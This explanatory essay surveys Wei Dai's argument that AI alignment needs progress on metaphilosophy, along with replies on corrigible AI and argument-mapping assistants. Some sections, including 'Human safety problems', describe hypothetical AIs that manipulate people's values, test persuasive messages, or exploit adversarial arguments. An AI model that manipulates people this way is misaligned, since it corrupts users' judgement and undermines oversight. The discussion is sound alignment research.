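# Wei Dai's case that AI alignment neglects metaphilosophy and philosophical competence

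## What Wei Dai means by philosophy and metaphilosophy

Wei Dai is a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and cryptocurrency systems. The research organisation Forethought, introducing an interview, also credits him with long-standing contributions to AI safety, decision theory and metaphilosophy. Since 2010 he has argued, mostly in short essays on the forum LessWrong, that a good outcome from advanced AI depends on hard philosophical questions, such as what is valuable and how a rational agent should decide. In his view, an AI, or a civilisation of people and AIs, that acted on wrong answers could waste most of the future's potential, even if every machine did as its owner wished. He concludes that people should study how philosophical reasoning works and how to make AIs good at it, and he finds that almost nobody is doing so.

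AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers, their users or humanity want. Intent alignment is the narrower aim of making an AI try to do what its operator wants. A corrigible AI accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Neither intent alignment nor corrigibility makes the person in charge wiser. An intent-aligned AI gives an operator with confused views on ethics a powerful means of acting on them. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), his latest statement of the position, Wei Dai therefore considers it over-optimistic to think that an AI would be safe just because it is aligned or corrigible.

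Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning correct. Philosophical competence is the ability to reach good answers to philosophical questions, and a person, an AI or a whole civilisation can have more or less of it. Some writers combine the terms. LessWrong's index of posts on *Meta-Philosophy* lists two from April 2018, by a user called zhukeepa, with "metaphilosophical competence" in the title. Wei Dai avoids that phrase because he uses "metaphilosophy" for a field of study and "philosophical competence" for a skill. A good philosopher may have no theory of how good philosophy works, just as most people speak grammatically without any theory of grammar. Wei Dai still often mentions the two together, because he thinks solving metaphilosophy is the best way to make AIs philosophically competent.

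### From probability to metaphilosophy

Wei Dai came to metaphilosophy by asking where each subject he studied came from. *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) describes this path, leaving out a long detour through cryptography. He was interested in science at about ten and the philosophy of science at about fifteen. At about twenty, he thought probability theory offered an elegant solution to the philosophy of science. On this view, a belief is a degree of confidence, which a reasoner revises by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. The reasoner starts from a "universal prior", which gives some initial probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and more to those with shorter programs. But he ran into puzzles about what to believe when someone might be copied or might forget, and neither he nor others could fully solve them. At about twenty-five, he turned to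 decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, because he thought probability theory rested on it. Decision theory also proved hard to finish. It seemed to come from philosophers trying to do philosophy, and by about thirty-five he was asking what they were doing.

He estimates that each of these steps left behind 90 to 99 per cent of the people who had come that far with him. This puzzles him, because any serious problem seems to him to lead to metaphilosophy if one keeps asking such questions. A commenter on the essay objected that if thinking hard enough about anything leads to metaphilosophy, then the category includes everything, which is usually a sign of confusion. The commenter added that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there may be no correct preferences. Wei Dai agreed that this was possible and wished that more people would study it.

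His first essay on the subject, *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), argues that to create "Friendly AI", LessWrong's name at the time for a powerful AI that is safe and good for humanity, people would have to either solve most of the outstanding problems in philosophy or understand philosophy well enough to program an AI to do it. They would have only decades to do this. He was not optimistic about either approach, but the second, metaphilosophy, seemed slightly easier to him, or at least less effort had gone into it.

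Most of the essay is about why human beings are better at philosophy than one would expect. Wei Dai's evidence is the history of probability and decision theory. People once had no concept of probability. They went on to study gambles and expected value, then subjective probability, Bayesian updating, the maximisation of expected utility and the universal prior, and recently came to see that these ideas are probably wrong or incomplete. That last step counts as progress too, because a purely mechanical reasoner could not find a flaw in its own best theory of reasoning. Wei Dai's example is an agent that maximises expected utility and starts from the universal prior. Such an agent might be highly intelligent, but it could never come to see that the prior was wrong, because it has no other standpoint from which to judge it.

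People can criticise theories of probability, though evolution had no reason to equip foragers to do so. Wei Dai suggested three possible explanations. Nearly all possible minds may have philosophical ability, with the utility maximiser a rare exception; evolution may have produced the ability as a side effect of selecting for something else; or humanity may have been lucky. He did not know how to tell which is right. The answer matters to anyone building a new kind of mind, who could expect it to have philosophical ability without designing it in if the ability is nearly universal, but not if humans got it by luck. He was also unsure how far philosophical truths hold for every mind. It seemed to him an objective fact that the universal prior is wrong, and that a mind unable to see this is missing something. In ethics, he thought that objective truth either does not exist or is much harder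 to find. Whether it exists is a question for metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and whether any are objectively true.

### Philosophy as the method for questions without a method

Nine years later, Wei Dai gave his fullest account of what philosophy is in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). He offers several overlapping descriptions but no strict definition. He starts by describing philosophy as what people do when they try to answer confusing questions, or questions for which they have no other established method. Finding the area of a field doesn't require philosophy, but deciding whether it is wrong to kill insects does, because people do not agree on what would settle the question.

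He explains why some questions are like this using the machine-learning concept of distributional shift, which occurs when a system encounters cases unlike the examples it learned from. Wei Dai observed that machine-learning systems then tend to continue as before and extrapolate more or less at random, whereas people sometimes notice that a case is strange and feel confused. His example is the question of whether insects count morally, or reinforcement-learning algorithms, which are programs that learn by trial and reward. People's moral habits come from dealing with other people and a few familiar animals. A program that pursues reward resembles these in some ways and differs in others, and habit does not settle which resemblances matter. A person can then stop and reason about what makes anything count morally, and so extend old judgements to the new case in a principled way. The contrast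 with machines describes the systems of 2019, but the claim about people does not depend on it.

A commenter proposed a simpler account of the confusion. If someone tosses a coin a thousand times and sees only heads, a Bayesian reasoner's beliefs concentrate on "always heads". When the next toss is tails, those beliefs spread out again, and the feeling of confusion is a useful signal to explore before betting any more. This is a fair model of noticing that something is off, but it covers less of what comes afterwards. The gambler knows that more tosses will help, whereas observing more insects will not by itself establish what moral standing consists in.

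Wei Dai next suggests that philosophy may be a fully general way of solving problems, though only because there seems to be no reason to think otherwise. He is more confident that it is painfully slow. A person could spend a lifetime on one problem without becoming very confident in an answer, and humanity has worked on some problems for thousands of years without a final solution. This explains how people can have a general method for handling strange situations and still be in danger from them, since they may have to make a decision long before they can reach an answer this way.

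Because philosophy is slow but general, Wei Dai argues that people should use it to develop faster methods. For example, people used philosophy to work out the scientific method, which then settled thousands of scientific questions they would otherwise have had to tackle philosophically, one at a time. Philosophical work on logic did the same for mathematical problems, and decision theory did it for decisions. Metaphilosophy would do the same for philosophy itself.

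Readers doubted that the move would work for philosophy. One asked why anyone would expect a person who cannot understand mathematics to contribute to metamathematics. Another pointed out that automating a task is usually harder than performing it. People walked, for example, long before they could program a robot to walk. On this view, philosophers would have to solve many particular problems before they might see what the solutions had in common. Wei Dai replied that people already do philosophy, though very slowly, and that this is the equivalent of walking. He added that a class of problems can be easier to understand than one of its members, as when an AI programmed with a good decision theory solves a complicated decision problem that its programmers barely understand. These replies show that the project could succeed but give little reason to expect that it will, and his historical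 examples are all cases in which the move worked. He described the work as a small chance of a large benefit, and in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* he reported little progress of his own.

Wei Dai's standard for success is that people understand what doing philosophy involves, or should involve, at least as well as they now understand what doing mathematics or science involves. A commenter had suggested a less demanding test, in which researchers would keep improving models of philosophical reasoning until the models agreed with one another and with careful human reasoners. Wei Dai thought this much riskier, because all the models might fail on some class of philosophical problems that nobody has yet realised exists, and so nobody would think to test for it.

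### Two comparisons from computing

Wei Dai reasons that if philosophy can solve any problem in a very large class, it must be at least as demanding as the hardest problem in that class. He compares it with mathematics, where disputes resemble the problems computer scientists call NP, whose solutions are quick to check once found. A sceptic can go through a proof line by line, however long it took to find, and in practice the dispute ends after perhaps a couple more rounds of finding and repairing flaws. In philosophy, there may be no number of rounds, fixed in advance, that is enough to settle every question. A commenter explained that philosophers, unlike mathematicians, have not agreed on a small set of permitted steps, so an opponent can challenge any step with an argument, someone else can undermine that argument with another, and each further round can reverse the verdict of the last.

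This is a conjecture, which Wei Dai hedges with "potentially" and does not prove. The commenter noted that philosophy might rest on axioms that people have not yet found, in which case it would all eventually become mathematics. Another reader objected that philosophers need only find methods and can leave the hard cases to those who apply them, so philosophy need not be as hard as the hardest problem it helps to solve. This objection has some force, since Wei Dai himself advises working on methods. But the contrast with proof still holds, because people can also argue endlessly about whether a method is sound.

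The other comparison is with a machine described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, solves a problem by writing an answer and halting, so the user knows that the answer is final. A General Turing Machine may go back and edit what it has written. It counts as solving a problem if, after finitely many edits, its output is correct and never changes again, even if the machine never halts. The user can't tell from the tape when the answer has become final.

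For example, this allows a General Turing Machine to determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop running, which no ordinary Turing machine can do. It writes "no", starts the program, and changes the answer to "yes" if the program stops. It makes at most one edit and always ends up with the right answer. But a user who reads "no" after a thousand years cannot tell whether that answer is final, because the program might still stop.

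Wei Dai thinks philosophy is much like this. People keep changing their minds, or their degrees of confidence, as new arguments arrive, and never really know when they have reached a correct answer. In the comments on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, a reader had already brought up related work by Kevin Kelly, who holds that anyone reasoning from evidence must expect to change their mind several times on the way to the truth, and should choose methods that keep those changes few. This would at least let us compare methods without knowing when any of them has reached the truth.

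Someone who owned a General Turing Machine that was the only means of solving some very important problems would try to find out how it worked and make copies or, failing that, put layers of protection around it. For philosophy, protection might mean stopping technological progress by worldwide agreement, or having AIs take their final goals from simulated people who reason undisturbed in a safe virtual environment. One might also train an AI to imitate the machine's visible behaviour. But the machine may have internal states that nobody can observe, and nobody could verify that the imitation would settle on the same answers without understanding how the machine works. Wei Dai develops this worry with a three-part model of philosophical reasoning.

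All of this assumes that human philosophy converges on the truth if left alone for long enough. From the inside, a machine that will eventually settle on the right answer looks the same as one that will settle on a wrong answer or never settle. The evidence for convergence is the historical progress that surprised Wei Dai in 2010, and in 2026 he still wrote that humans had progressed "seemingly, mysteriously".

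### Objections to the account

In the discussion of *AGIs as collectives* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo complained that most of these descriptions fit thinking or reasoning of any kind. He also asked what it could mean to "solve" metaphilosophy. A person born a thousand years ago, he said, might have claimed with equal conviction that the most important thing was progress on metatheology. Ngo wanted a description of metaphilosophy so clear that nobody could have given a matching description of metatheology without noticing that the idea was useless. Wei Dai's account partly addresses the complaint. A chess player reasons under rules that determine who has won, while philosophy in Wei Dai's sense begins where people have no such rules. The demand for clarity is harder to meet. Toby Ord, a philosopher sympathetic to Wei Dai's position, wrote under *The Long (Self-)Correction* that he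 was unsure how to turn "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement. *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Ruthenis's prize-winning essay on automating both, starts from the lack of any robust definition by which to judge whether an attempt at philosophy has succeeded. Without such a definition, nobody can measure philosophical competence well.

A commenter on the 2019 essay denied that philosophers answer questions, saying they are good at posing them and at breaking big ones into pieces small enough for some science to work on, but terrible at finding answers. In the 2010 discussion, a reader made a similar point, that once a question has a definite answer it stops being philosophy and becomes mathematics or science. Someone, apparently Wei Dai, replied that this explains philosophy's poor reputation, because people look at the confusion in the fields still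 called philosophy and forget that philosophical progress turned others into sciences. Asked for examples from the last 150 years, readers named psychology, mathematical logic, decision theory and subjective probability, though one thought it clear that no new field had split off in the last thirty years.

Logic is a difficult case for the objector, who conceded that Russell and Wittgenstein posed a question and also answered it, using truth tables. The two sides disagree less about present-day philosophy than they seem to. Wei Dai has credited analytic philosophy with asking important questions and proposing plausible answers, though he faults individual philosophers for misplaced confidence. The objection also barely weakens the argument about AI, because somebody has to frame a question correctly before a science can take it over, and no science has yet taken over the question of which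 beings count morally.

In a later exchange another researcher asked Wei Dai for a detailed account of what has gone best in the world and of how metaphilosophical competence, or reasoning from consequences, contributed to it. Without that, the researcher said, it was hard to trust metaphilosophy or even to know what it was. Wei Dai took the question to be about philosophical competence and admitted that really good examples were hard to think of, which he put down to humans being very bad at both things. His list included:

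- the game theory of nuclear deterrence, which has helped to prevent large-scale war so far;
- the influence of economics on policy towards property rights, markets and monopolies;
- the progress of analytic philosophy;
- the attention that some philosophers and movements have paid to moral uncertainty and AI safety;
- a change of strategy, in response to arguments, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation.

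The first two are large benefits, if one accepts the causal story, but they owe at least as much to mathematics and observation as to philosophy. The last two count as benefits mainly if one already shares Wei Dai's concerns. In none of the four did the world improve because people came to understand philosophical reasoning itself. The closest example is in the 2019 essay, where philosophers work out the methods of logic and science, and Wei Dai has mixed feelings even about those methods. He has remarked, not entirely seriously, that inventing them was a bad idea because they permanently sped up science and technology but gave philosophy only a temporary boost.

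## The argument from philosophical difficulty

Wei Dai set out his main argument in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), a short post on LessWrong. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A good long-term future requires right answers to many philosophical questions that people find hard.
2. People know of only a few routes by which AIs, or the people who direct them, could come to act on right answers.
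3. Competition, poor coordination and the weaknesses of human judgement make each route likely to fail.
4. So the target that AI developers have to hit is smaller than it looks, and an AI that does what its operator wants may still miss it.

The post lists five routes. Wei Dai had thought of three himself, and other people had suggested two more.

### One question, five routes

Whether digital minds can be harmed is a question that shows what each route would involve. A digital mind is one that runs on a computer, such as a software copy of a human brain or an AI that has experiences. Suppose a company could run billions of digital workers. If they suffer and nobody believes it, the future could contain more misery than all of the past. But if they feel nothing, people who protect them give up a great deal for no one's benefit.

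In a 2018 discussion, Wei Dai imagined a player who finds that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. May the player switch the game off? Does it help to save the game first, if the player never means to resume it? What if a second, identical copy is running on the same computer? Leaving everything on isn't a safe choice either, because it could waste resources that would create more value elsewhere.

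People could try to answer the question before they build powerful AI, and program the answer in. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a collection of brief later notes, Dai writes that solving AI welfare may depend on a good understanding of consciousness, a notoriously hard problem. One reader there proposed that a life is bad for the one living it only if they prefer to be dead. On this view, language models are no cause for concern, because developers already train them to want to exist. Someone replied that evolution could have given animals a desire to live even if their lives are bad on balance. If that is possible, training an AI to want to exist might only hide the harm. Programmers would also need to settle every other important question before they build powerful AI.

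Alternatively, people could solve metaphilosophy and build the solution into an AI, which would then work out what anyone owes to digital minds. Such an AI could tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. Wei Dai thinks solving metaphilosophy may take at least several decades, judging by the pace of progress in metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics. A developer racing against others is unlikely to wait that long.

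An AI could instead learn philosophy from people, but if it merely copied what they now say about digital minds, it would copy their confusion. In a December 2018 post that LessWrong lists under *Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai proposed a more careful version. The AI would take its final goal from idealised humans, such as simulated people in a safe virtual environment. Simulating them would take too much computing power at first, so the designers would hint to the AI that it can serve its goal for now by learning from actual people. If those people's values later became corrupted, a sufficiently powerful AI could stop relying on them and work out what to do from its original goal. But the idealised humans would themselves be digital minds, so anyone using this method would have to take a view on whether such minds can be harmed before the method could help answer that question.

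Humanity could also pause for a long reflection and not mass-produce digital minds until people had settled how to treat them. Wei Dai spoke of thousands or millions of years, an idea he thought came from an interview with the philosopher William MacAskill. He considered it fairly likely that people would need at least a century. Any company or country that went ahead with digital workers in the meantime would gain an advantage over those that waited. His later notes suggest a pause of several decades. A reader replied that even a consensus in favour would produce at most a "speed bump".

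The remaining possibility is to build corrigible AIs and leave the philosophy to their users. Users who cared about digital minds would refrain from creating any, and their AIs would keep these users safe while they thought the question through. If enough users were like this, the outcome would be mostly good. This option requires the least philosophical work from AI designers, and it has been the subject of most of the dispute.

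### Human safety problems

Wei Dai doubts that users' judgement would stay sound during the wait. He calls the ways it can fail "human safety problems", by analogy with known problems in AI. A wiki entry called *Human safety problem* quotes a description of a human as "a really badly designed AI", full of security holes, unsure of its final goals, and safe only in that it has passed tests on a narrow range of inputs. Machine-learning systems fail under distributional shift and on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause an error, such as a photograph that a program misidentifies because someone changed a few pixels. Wei Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar faults.

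An AI could trigger these faults while trying to help. It could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up. It could offer them pleasures that are harder to resist than today's video games and social media. An AI that tries to find out what its user wants most is in effect searching for the input that the user's values respond to most strongly, which may be an adversarial example. A user who asked for arguments about digital minds might get one that was wrong but extremely persuasive.

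People would also have reason to use AIs to change one another's values. A firm that rented out digital workers would profit if the public came to believe that such workers feel nothing. Its AI could try many messages and see which ones worked. Training an AI to defend people is much harder, because nobody knows how to distinguish manipulation from useful information. People could cut off all contact with outsiders, but that would stunt their moral development. Wei Dai also expects AIs with simple goals to have an advantage in this contest over AIs whose users have complicated values and are unsure of them.

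Other researchers doubted the comparison with machine learning. One pointed out that people can reason explicitly and often know the limits of their knowledge. These abilities have served people well in conditions far from those in which they evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to ones they have seen. Wei Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, but said both can err in the same direction. He suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases in which human manipulators had already defeated this check. These examples show that persuasion can corrupt people's values on a large scale, but not how much worse AI would make the problem. Wei Dai has said that he would love to see empirical evidence on how serious it is.

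Another reader asked what it could mean for a person's values to be corrupted. A classifier is wrong when its label doesn't match the picture, but what could a person's values fail to match, if they are themselves the standard? One possible answer is that people disown some changes of mind when they learn what caused them. Someone who stopped caring about digital minds because of an argument with a hidden flaw would probably want the old view back after discovering the flaw. This gives corruption a meaning even if there is no objective moral truth, and it also means that people have to reason well to notice corruption.

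### How much philosophy a good future needs

A reader of the 2019 post questioned the first premise, suggesting that perhaps only the best possible future requires full answers to philosophical questions, and a pretty good one requires far less. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith holds a related view, that people need only take the next steps well. Wei Dai conceded a significant chance that humanity would be lucky in this way, but he thought it unwise to rely on luck when trying to minimise the risk of catastrophe. One of his reasons was that people might be able to influence universes bigger or richer than this one, and would lose a great deal if they never worked out how, or whether, to do so.

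The reader accepted this as a reason to put more effort into philosophy, since a lot of value might be at risk, but was not persuaded that a pretty good future required enormous philosophical progress. Wei Dai then asked about human safety problems, which he saw few ways to fix without much more philosophical progress.

Digital minds are a better example for his purpose than distant universes. A civilisation may be a fine place to live even if it never influences another universe, but not if it depends on billions of suffering digital workers. Many other questions matter less or allow for compromise. A later commenter on LessWrong thought that philosophy and politics together could secure perhaps 80 to 90 per cent of the future's value much more easily than all of it, partly through bargains between people with different moral views. But bargains protect those who take part in them, and people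 would have to decide whether digital minds count before including them. The premise therefore holds in a weaker form, that a good future requires people to avoid disastrous mistakes on some hard questions. Wei Dai has not established that it requires right answers to many of them.

### Whether the list of routes is complete

Another commenter responded to the list by saying that, outside a mathematical proof, a claim that there are only so many ways to do something usually reflects a lack of imagination. Wei Dai replied that he hadn't claimed this. He had listed the ways that he and others had come up with, and had asked elsewhere what else might be possible. But he argued that if people work on a problem for some time and all the plausible approaches they find look difficult, that is evidence that the problem is hard.

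The commenter, who knew physics, agreed that it was some evidence. After physicists had found quantum theories of electromagnetism and the weak force, they expected to do the same for gravity, but half a century later they had made very little progress. The commenter also gave a counterexample. Quantum theories of this kind seemed to have an unavoidable mathematical defect, called the Landau pole, and Soviet physicists rejected the whole approach for years because of it. Other physicists developed methods for working around such problems, and quantum electrodynamics became the most precise theory in physics, though it is still mathematically inconsistent. The commenter suspected that AI alignment could likewise make adequate progress without resolving its philosophical difficulties.

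Physicists knew that their unsound theory worked because they could compare its predictions with measurements. A society that adopted a wrong theory of digital minds might never get such feedback, especially if it had trained those minds to say they were content, so the comparison with physics is less reassuring than it seems. Still, the list of routes may well be incomplete, since it had already grown from three to five, and the second premise is sound only as a report of what people have thought of so far.

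The conclusion also does not follow from the premises, because each route could be likely to fail without it being likely that all of them will. If each of five routes had a 70 per cent chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance that all five failed would be 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. The argument is much stronger if the routes tend to fail together. Competition gives some reason to think they would, because it leaves less time to solve problems beforehand, makes a worldwide halt unstable and rewards companies for giving users whatever they ask for.

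### Shah's case for corrigible AI

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was summarizing the post for a newsletter, was most optimistic about corrigible AI. He thought it might "just work" if enough of the people overseeing AIs cared about philosophical questions. He was very uncertain, and agreed that the problem seemed real and that almost no one was working on it.

Wei Dai answered that careful overseers would not be enough without some protection against the corruption of values, and that he had seen no plausible plan for providing it. Shah regarded deliberate corruption as mainly a problem of incentives, which policy might address. He thought accidental corruption could be handled through the overseers, because those who cared about philosophy would worry about their values drifting and tell the AI so, and a corrigible AI would then take care.

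Wei Dai's reply focused on who the overseers are. If companies compete for customers, their AIs will have to satisfy the customers, who may be neither careful nor interested in philosophy. If the AIs answer to the companies instead, a few people get tremendous power, which is also corrupting. A cautious AI would also have to ask its overseer many questions in a fast-moving world, and the questions themselves might corrupt the overseer. Shah hoped that most power would stay with the overseers and that governments would stop users from seriously harming others. He agreed that the concentration of power was a problem, but thought an AI could hold back the dangerous questions while it helped people develop a theory of how values become corrupted.

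Shah then extended this idea to metaphilosophy. If solving it is the most promising approach, people could build a corrigible AI first and solve metaphilosophy with its help. Wei Dai objected that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem. If people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level, he argued, AI probably won't help much with it, especially compared with how much it will speed up technology. Any corruption in the meantime may also be permanent.

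Shah found two ways to read this. One is that metaphilosophy is too hard for AI to help with, but that would be true whether or not people work on it now, so it is no reason to start. The other is that AI will be unable to help unless people work on metaphilosophy first, and he saw no argument for that. He also pointed out that technology already advances faster than philosophy, so Wei Dai needed the further claim that AI would widen the gap. Shah thought AI might even narrow it, because humans are only just capable of philosophy, which leaves more room for improvement. He described his intuitions about this as extremely fragile and probably wrong.

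Shah is right that Wei Dai had not shown that work on metaphilosophy must come first. But a corrigible AI can help with philosophy only while its overseers still want the help and can judge the results. Shah also expressed hopes about governance but did not give the plan Wei Dai had asked for.

### AI assistants that map arguments

Wei Dai had a similar exchange in 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum with Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who now works full-time on AI safety. Thornley doubts that philosophical difficulty makes alignment much harder. He thinks developers should, and probably will, build corrigible assistants with no philosophical views of their own to act on. People could then use the assistants to make philosophical progress.

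Thornley's proposal is more specific than Shah's. An assistant asked about digital minds would set out every possible view, explain why the views exclude one another and why no others are possible, and then give the most serious objections to each, the replies, the objections to those replies, and so on. He argues that philosophy has been slow because a human philosopher takes a lifetime to work out one small part of such an answer. He adds that philosophers make errors, so their successors cannot trust even that part, and that checking an argument takes almost as long as producing it.

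Wei Dai replied that such a map is a tree that grows exponentially. If every argument drew only three replies, the tenth round would contain 59,049 arguments and the twentieth about 3.5 billion, and nobody knows how many rounds a given problem needs. Someone has to choose which branches to pursue, and AIs may lack the judgement to choose well. People may not be able to read the result in time. If AI also speeds up technology and so raises urgent new questions, many people will be tempted to let the AIs draw the conclusions too.

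He also observed that philosophers who have read the same literature often reach different conclusions. This difficulty is more serious, because better software could prune the tree but would not by itself make readers agree. Thornley, who considers these problems very intractable, had noted that philosophers often differ in bedrock intuitions and cannot argue one another out of them. Two people with a perfect map of the debate on digital minds might still disagree on whether a computer that does everything a brain does could lack feelings.

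The map would still be valuable. It would expose errors, and people could learn from it that a comfortable view about digital minds rests on one doubtful assumption. If a good future mainly requires avoiding disastrous mistakes, the map might sometimes be enough. But people would need the right kind of assistant. In his introduction to an interview with Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Robert Wiblin writes that most people in AI are trying to give AIs good values. Harms instead wants an AI that defers entirely to its operators and has no views on how the world ought to be, which Wiblin says no AI company is working on. Thornley's assistants might not need to be so extreme, but his prediction that developers will aim for them is far from certain.

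The third premise, then, is only partly established. None of the five routes is dependable, which is enough to make the target smaller than it looks. Whether the route through corrigible AI is likely to fail depends largely on how much AI will speed up philosophy compared with technology, a question Shah and Wei Dai left open.

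## Will AI become good at philosophy by default?

Wei Dai expects AI to speed up science and technology much more than philosophy, because people understand science and mathematics well enough to write down, at least roughly, what counts as doing them correctly. For science he points to Bayesian reasoning from the universal prior, and for mathematics to logic and set theory. He considers both accounts very far from perfect, but thinks philosophy has nothing remotely like them. In the discussion of *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, he wrote that this kind of understanding lets people formalise a subject, make faster progress in it themselves and improve AIs' competence in it. A developer can set a model thousands of mathematical problems and reward it whenever a program confirms the proof, but nobody knows how to write a program that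 confirms an answer about the moral standing of insects.

### A three-part model of philosophical reasoning

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Wei Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts. Philosophers propose new ideas, arguments and counterarguments, and they evaluate existing ones. Everything they have considered so far also changes some hidden state in their minds, which affects how they propose and evaluate. For example, someone who spends years on philosophical questions about insects might come to distrust any intuition that depends on what an animal looks like. That person would then raise different objections and find some old ones less convincing, though the change would not appear in any published argument.

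Wei Dai thought machine learning might capture the second part, evaluation. Developers could train a model on people's judgments of arguments, then search for the arguments it rates most highly. But he thought there were too few examples of people proposing good new arguments for a model to learn to propose them, and that a model could not learn the hidden state from data because nobody can observe that state. He thought there was some chance that evaluation and search would be enough. But without a deeper understanding of metaphilosophy, he did not see how anyone could be confident that leaving out the other two parts would not lead to disaster.

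The model dates from 2019, and language models have since learned to propose arguments as well as judge them. They also reason at length before they answer, so earlier steps influence later ones. Wei Dai's claim about what machine learning can capture was therefore too strong. It is still unclear whether a language model's judgement can mature over a long inquiry as a good philosopher's does.

### The analogy with hands

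Wei Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) starts from a well-known failure of the image generators of the time, which produced beautiful landscapes but also hands with four or six fingers. People had suggested that hands were difficult because they take many poses, are often partly hidden by other objects, and make up only a small part of most training images. Philosophy has similar problems, since good examples are scarce and a lot of unhelpful text is labeled "philosophy".

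However, AI's difficulty with drawing hands was bound to be temporary, because hand anatomy is well understood, developers can always photograph more hands, and anyone can see when a picture is wrong. Philosophy has none of these advantages. Wei Dai later added that AI-generated hands had become a lot better, although leading models still could not count fingers. When shown a picture with eight fingers, three models answered ten and a fourth answered twelve. He had predicted that hands would improve, so the improvement does not count against his view of philosophy. But it shows that AI can be worse at some tasks than others only temporarily, so the case for a lasting gap in philosophy depends on the lack of feedback.

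A commenter asked why AIs would not learn philosophical competence from the existing literature and from human ratings of their answers. If they did not, the commenter argued, people would easily notice and would not voluntarily hand power to them, just as nobody would employ an AI as a mathematician if it were bad at mathematics. The commenter found it more plausible that people would be unable to tell good philosophy from philosophy that merely looks good. But the commenter thought the same was true of economic policy, so researchers might do better to work on the general problem of training AIs to be honest and competent.

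Wei Dai answered that bad economic policies can probably be reversed, but that philosophical incompetence could do permanent damage even without a deliberate handover. Technology would keep advancing faster than people's wisdom in using it. If people could permanently lock in their values, many might do so to show loyalty to a religion or ideology. AIs built to persuade could also use bad philosophical arguments that people do not know how to resist. He said he was very uncertain about many of the commenter's other questions, which left a lot of room for risk.

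Elsewhere, Dai has warned that partial progress could be dangerous. Almost nobody trusted the AIs of the time to do philosophy, but many more people might if the AIs seemed to improve more than they had, and it could be hard to change those people's minds. This is the best answer to the commenter, whose argument applies only to incompetence that people can see.

### Philosophy as one more science

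Timothy Williamson, a former Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, thinks philosophy is much less unusual than most philosophers believe. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* presents his view that philosophy is a science, though not a natural one, like mathematics. On this view, it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. Theoretical physics, for instance, might be closer to analytic philosophy than to experimental physics. Philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers, some great and some mediocre, rather than depending on a few visionaries.

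The post argues that if AI can automate the other sciences, it should be able to automate philosophy too, because their methods overlap. And if progress comes in small steps, many copies of an AI can work on different parts of a problem at once. The post still considers Wei Dai more likely to be right, but it was written to circulate the opposing view.

Wei Dai asked why people understand the nature of philosophy so much less well than that of other sciences, if philosophy is just another science. One commenter suggested that physicists and mathematicians can settle their definitions and then start work, while philosophers must also study how people form concepts, and have to use concepts to do it. Another commenter thought philosophy was distinctive because people so easily get stuck in wrong answers, since contradictions are harder to spot than in mathematics and observations seldom show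 that an answer is wrong.

The inference is weak because, as the second comment shows, two subjects can share their methods and still differ in how soon mistakes become apparent. A thousand copies of an AI working in parallel will make a thousand times as many mistakes as one copy, which is tolerable if experiments or proofs expose them. Even if Williamson is right about what philosophers do, AI could learn to do it much later than it learns chemistry.

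### How likely is competence by default?

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter persuaded by Wei Dai's writings put the chance that superintelligence will be philosophically competent by default at 30 or 40 per cent. The commenter assumed that developers had succeeded at intent alignment but had not tried hard to make the AI good at philosophy in particular. The commenter counted an AI as philosophically competent if it "wouldn't cause existential catastrophe through philosophical incompetence", a low standard that an AI could meet while being wrong about most of philosophy. Part of the commenter's evidence was that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, did far better in subjects with clear right answers, such as calculus, than in free-response writing.

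The person who had prompted this estimate replied by distinguishing weak from strong philosophical competence. Weak competence is skill at complex questions whose empirical answers nobody can yet check. Strong competence extends to every philosophical question, including those of metaethics. Developers can select for weak competence by testing models on questions whose answers the experimenters know but the models do not. The replier expected AIs to have some weak competence by the time they approached strong superintelligence, but made no such claim about strong competence, expressing only some hope that it would develop out of the weak kind.

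Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, is more optimistic about what is possible. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, he puts the odds at about 60 per cent that people could, at least in principle, create AIs that could answer important moral questions correctly. He places current models below doctoral students in philosophy but above most undergraduates. He argues that evolution did not select people for true philosophical beliefs but gave them a general ability to reason, which led them to some, and that general intelligence might do the same for AIs. He admits that reasoning may only make beliefs more consistent, in which case a thinker who started from the wrong intuitions would stay wrong.

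Adelstein also describes two ways to make AIs better at philosophy. In one, philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, the improved AIs grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if each generation can judge AIs that are better at philosophy than it is. In Forethought's 2026 interview with Adelstein, the host, Fin Moorhouse, doubted that it would work as well as it needs to. In the other, proposed by the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would train several superintelligences to reason in different ways, with some giving more weight to intuition, for example, and others to simplicity. Developers would then put the philosophical questions to the AIs that did best on questions with checkable answers. Shulman's plan makes good use of the feedback that exists, but a way of reasoning that does best at forecasting could still fail in ethics.

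### Capability and disposition

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) agrees with Wei Dai that philosophy helps people extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases, and that advanced AIs will face many such cases. Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He distinguishes the capability to do philosophy well from the disposition to use it. He expects the capability to arrive eventually, since an AI that is better than people at everything is by definition better at philosophy. He thinks it is harder to ensure that the AI reasons in ways people would endorse.

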